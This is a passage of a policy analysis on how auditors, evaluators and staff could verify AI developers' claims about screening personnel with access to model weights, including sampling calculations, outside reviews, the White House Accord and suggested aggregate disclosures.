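Anyone can check Meta's promise by reading its reports, but this would show only that Meta had written something on the subject, and one vague sentence might be enough to keep the promise.

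Only someone with access to personnel files could check whether Amazon follows its rule. The EU's AI Office has the clearest right to request such evidence, but only from companies under its authority and only about their most capable models.

A live test can find problems that don't appear in records. A log might show a second person's approval for every recorded session, but it cannot show a route to the weights that bypasses the log. A tester with an engineer's ordinary permissions could look for such a route. In Linwei Ding's case, Google's location alarm was apparently unreliable, which someone at Google could have discovered by lending a colleague a badge. A test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that does, because it covers only the routes the tester tried that day.

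Google DeepMind's statement is harder to test because of the word "effectively". An auditor could confirm that Google runs background checks, but not that they are enough, since Google DeepMind has not said how much insider misuse would be too much. Even if an employee misused a model, Google DeepMind could reply that its controls dealt with most of the risk.

### Rewriting "personnel are screened"

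OpenAI's statement that "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened" would be hard to confirm, because an auditor would first have to decide what counts as screening. A testable version might read:

> Everyone who can read, copy or change our unreleased model weights, or give someone else that ability, must pass a check of their identity, criminal record, past employment, finances and outside business interests. This includes contractors. We repeat the check at least every two years. On 1 January, the check was missing, overdue or waived for fewer than 5 percent of these people.

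This version defines the group, the check, the interval and the rate of exceptions. It covers fewer people than OpenAI's sentence, which applies to all personnel, but it includes those who could do the most damage.

Suppose the group has 2,000 people. An auditor picks 59 of them at random and finds a completed check from the past two years in every file.

If exactly 5 percent of the group had a missing check, each sampled file would have about a 95 percent chance of being in order. The chance that all 59 were in order would be 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.0485. If more than 5 percent were missing, the chance would be lower. A company with a missing rate of 5 percent or more would therefore get a clean result less than one time in 20, so if all 59 files are in order, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 5 percent. A sample of 58 would just miss that standard,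 at about 0.051.

Once a group is large, its size hardly affects how many files the auditor needs to read, so 59 files would also be enough for 20,000 people. For a group of 100, 45 files would be enough. If a developer followed RAND's suggestion that at most 50 people should work directly with the weights, the auditor could read all their files.

To show that the missing rate is below 1 percent, the auditor would need 299 clean files. A company missing only 2 percent of its checks would still fail the 59-file test about 70 percent of the time, because the sample would include at least one missing check. To allow for one missing check, the auditor could examine 93 files instead, but would have to choose that rule before opening any of them.

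The auditor also has to choose the files, because the company could otherwise pick 59 good ones. Confirming some of the checks with the firm that ran them would help detect paperwork that someone at the company filled in shortly before the audit.

### What 59 clean files leave unproved

The sample is good evidence that the company usually follows its own rule. But fewer than 5 percent of 2,000 people could still be 99 people, and one thief is enough to steal the weights. Far fewer employees can copy the complete weights, so an auditor should check all of them.

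The result also depends on whether the list of 2,000 names is complete. If the company compiled it from job titles, it might have left out a network administrator who can grant himself access, a contractor whose account nobody closed, or a technician at a cloud provider. The auditor would never draw their names, so all 59 files could be perfect even if these people were never checked. It would be better to list every account that can reach the weights and match each one to a person, though this would still miss someone who can physically reach the machines but has no account.

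The files also don't show that the check would catch a spy. An intelligence service would presumably prefer a recruit with no criminal record and no alarming debts, and that recruit's file would look like everyone else's. To measure how often screening catches spies, the company would have to know how many the screening had missed.

A company could test part of this by sending fake applicants with invented work histories through its vetting process and counting how many the process caught. But the test would measure only how well the process detects lies about the past.

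### Existing certificates and reviews

OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification among the assessments that validate its security controls. Either could provide evidence about screening, and a SOC 2 auditor might have sampled personnel files much as described above. However, OpenAI's framework does not indicate whether these assessments tested screening or covered the systems that hold the weights.

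OpenAI promises that if its yearly assessment of the Frontier Governance Framework shows the company is not following the EU's Code of Practice, it will draw up and carry out a plan to fix the problem. But it does not promise to have an outsider conduct the assessment or to publish the findings.

Anthropic promises two kinds of outside review in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is an external review of its Risk Reports, which becomes compulsory only when a report meets both of these conditions:

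- The report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers cannot meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions because important information is missing. The chief executive, the board, the officer responsible for the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that judgement.

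The Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review when these conditions do not apply, and that review may be private. Anthropic reportedly activated part of the policy in November 2026. If that part was the automated research threshold, the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, will probably meet the first condition.

External reviewers would see almost everything in the report, because Anthropic could hide text from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They could read the caveats that Anthropic withheld from the public in August about six of its ten weight-security controls. Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they thought the redactions were reasonable. If a reviewer found that a caveat made two-party approval nearly meaningless, it could say that it disagreed with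 Anthropic's account, but it could not reveal the caveat.

This would be a useful check on Anthropic's description of its access controls, but not an audit. Reviewers receive the report and some answers to their questions, but the policy does not promise them access logs or personnel files. Anthropic selects them for their experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities and does not require experience in vetting people, although it can split a report between reviewers with different expertise. Unless the redacted text discusses screening, reviewers will have no claim about it to check.

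The second outside review takes place about once a year, regardless of how capable Anthropic's models are. A third party assesses whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm, for example, that at least 200 employees received the unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic does not promise in the policy to screen its engineers, so the reviewer could not find it in breach on that point. Anthropic does not commit to publishing this review.

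Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) refers to several outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports that it worked on with METR over the previous year. It is unclear whether any of them examined controls on staff. They probably did not test a claim about screening, because the February report's list of security controls did not include one.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

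In the same update, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

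These terms would let METR check access controls much better than it could by reviewing a finished report. A METR researcher could ask an engineer to demonstrate how she requests the weights, and might notice if her colleagues approved every request within seconds. Staff screening would be harder to examine, because a company would not normally let its own risk assessors read their colleagues' personnel files. METR would probably need separate permission, or help from someone who already handles those files.

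Anthropic has a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators working inside a company can speak directly to employees and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". The tasks listed for Accenture, such as trying to break models' safeguards, all concern models. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

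More than 100 people have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to assess companies' "operational" practices, which could include vetting, as well as their models. Evaluators would also keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may find the last condition difficult to meet, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks more generally whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

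Evaluators who work inside a company can become insiders, so the auditor's list should also include any who could access the model weights.

### Staff who report problems

Employees may notice a false statement long before an auditor does. For example, a recruiter might know that a contractor started work without a background check. If nobody has checked him since, that would disprove OpenAI's claim about screening.

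Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. They can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom is an executive who does not work under the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, protect its author from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it "may provide public notice".

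This channel is useful to a security engineer who discovers that Anthropic has dropped two-party approval without reporting the change. It is less useful to a recruiter who sees that someone skipped a background check, because the policy does not require one. The recruiter might have a stronger case if Anthropic had described its screening in its separate framework for California, where a false statement can lead to a penalty.

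Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. This makes it easier for a former employee to contradict the company publicly, but a duty of confidentiality could still prevent her from publishing the records needed to prove her claim.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which later White House statements list under SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, a company that signs should have four layers of oversight:

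1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

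*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its "technical safety controls". By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for the board committee to have met. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

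Staff screening probably falls outside these commitments. The first layer concerns how models behave, and a background check is not a technical control in the ordinary sense. Access limits and two-party approval fit the commitments better, because software enforces them and they help prevent tampering with a model. A company could include screening in its minimum standards, but the published commitments do not require it.

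The company can also influence what its auditor examines. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the Accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. An auditor could agree to examine only the systems that monitor models, find them satisfactory and never check who can read the weights. A customer who saw "independently audited" might assume that the audit also covered insider risk.

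Another difficulty is that companies have to hire an auditor a month before their standards are due, so they may be tempted to ask the auditor to help write the standards. The auditor would then be assessing its own work, which Desai gives as a reason to question an auditor's objectivity.

The Accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The auditors are to report to the board committee, and the agreed schedule has no date for publishing their findings. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, so the Accord does not apply to the developer with the clearest public statement on background checks.

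### Figures that developers could publish

Privacy law in many countries limits what employers may collect or disclose about a person's convictions and finances. Developers also have good reason not to name the people with access to model weights, since a list would help anyone looking for an employee to bribe or threaten.

Despite both problems, an auditor could test the rewritten claim. She would need to know when each check took place, whether it covered the promised topics and whether the person passed, but not how much the person owes.

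The public could learn a good deal from totals alone:

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Roughly how many people can read the weights, and how many can copy them | How large the risk from insiders might be |
| Share of those people whose check is missing, overdue or waived | Whether the company follows its own screening rule |
| Share of accounts with weight access that an auditor could match to a named person | Whether the list of people is complete |
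| Share of sessions with weight access that had a second person's approval | Whether staff bypass multi-party authorisation |
| Number of people who were refused access or lost it after a check, over several years | Whether the results of screening affect decisions |

The last figure would answer a question that every developer except Amazon leaves unanswered. If a company had screened 3,000 people for weight access and refused none of them, a reader could ask whether the check was very lenient or whether earlier stages of hiring had already removed the doubtful candidates.

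Aggregate figures can still identify people when the group is small. If 20 employees can copy the weights and the company reports that 5 percent have an overdue check, that is one person, and colleagues may be able to work out who. The company could instead report "no more than 10 percent" or combine that group with a larger one. It could also publish the figure only after the overdue check was complete, so that a thief would learn about the gap only after it had closed.
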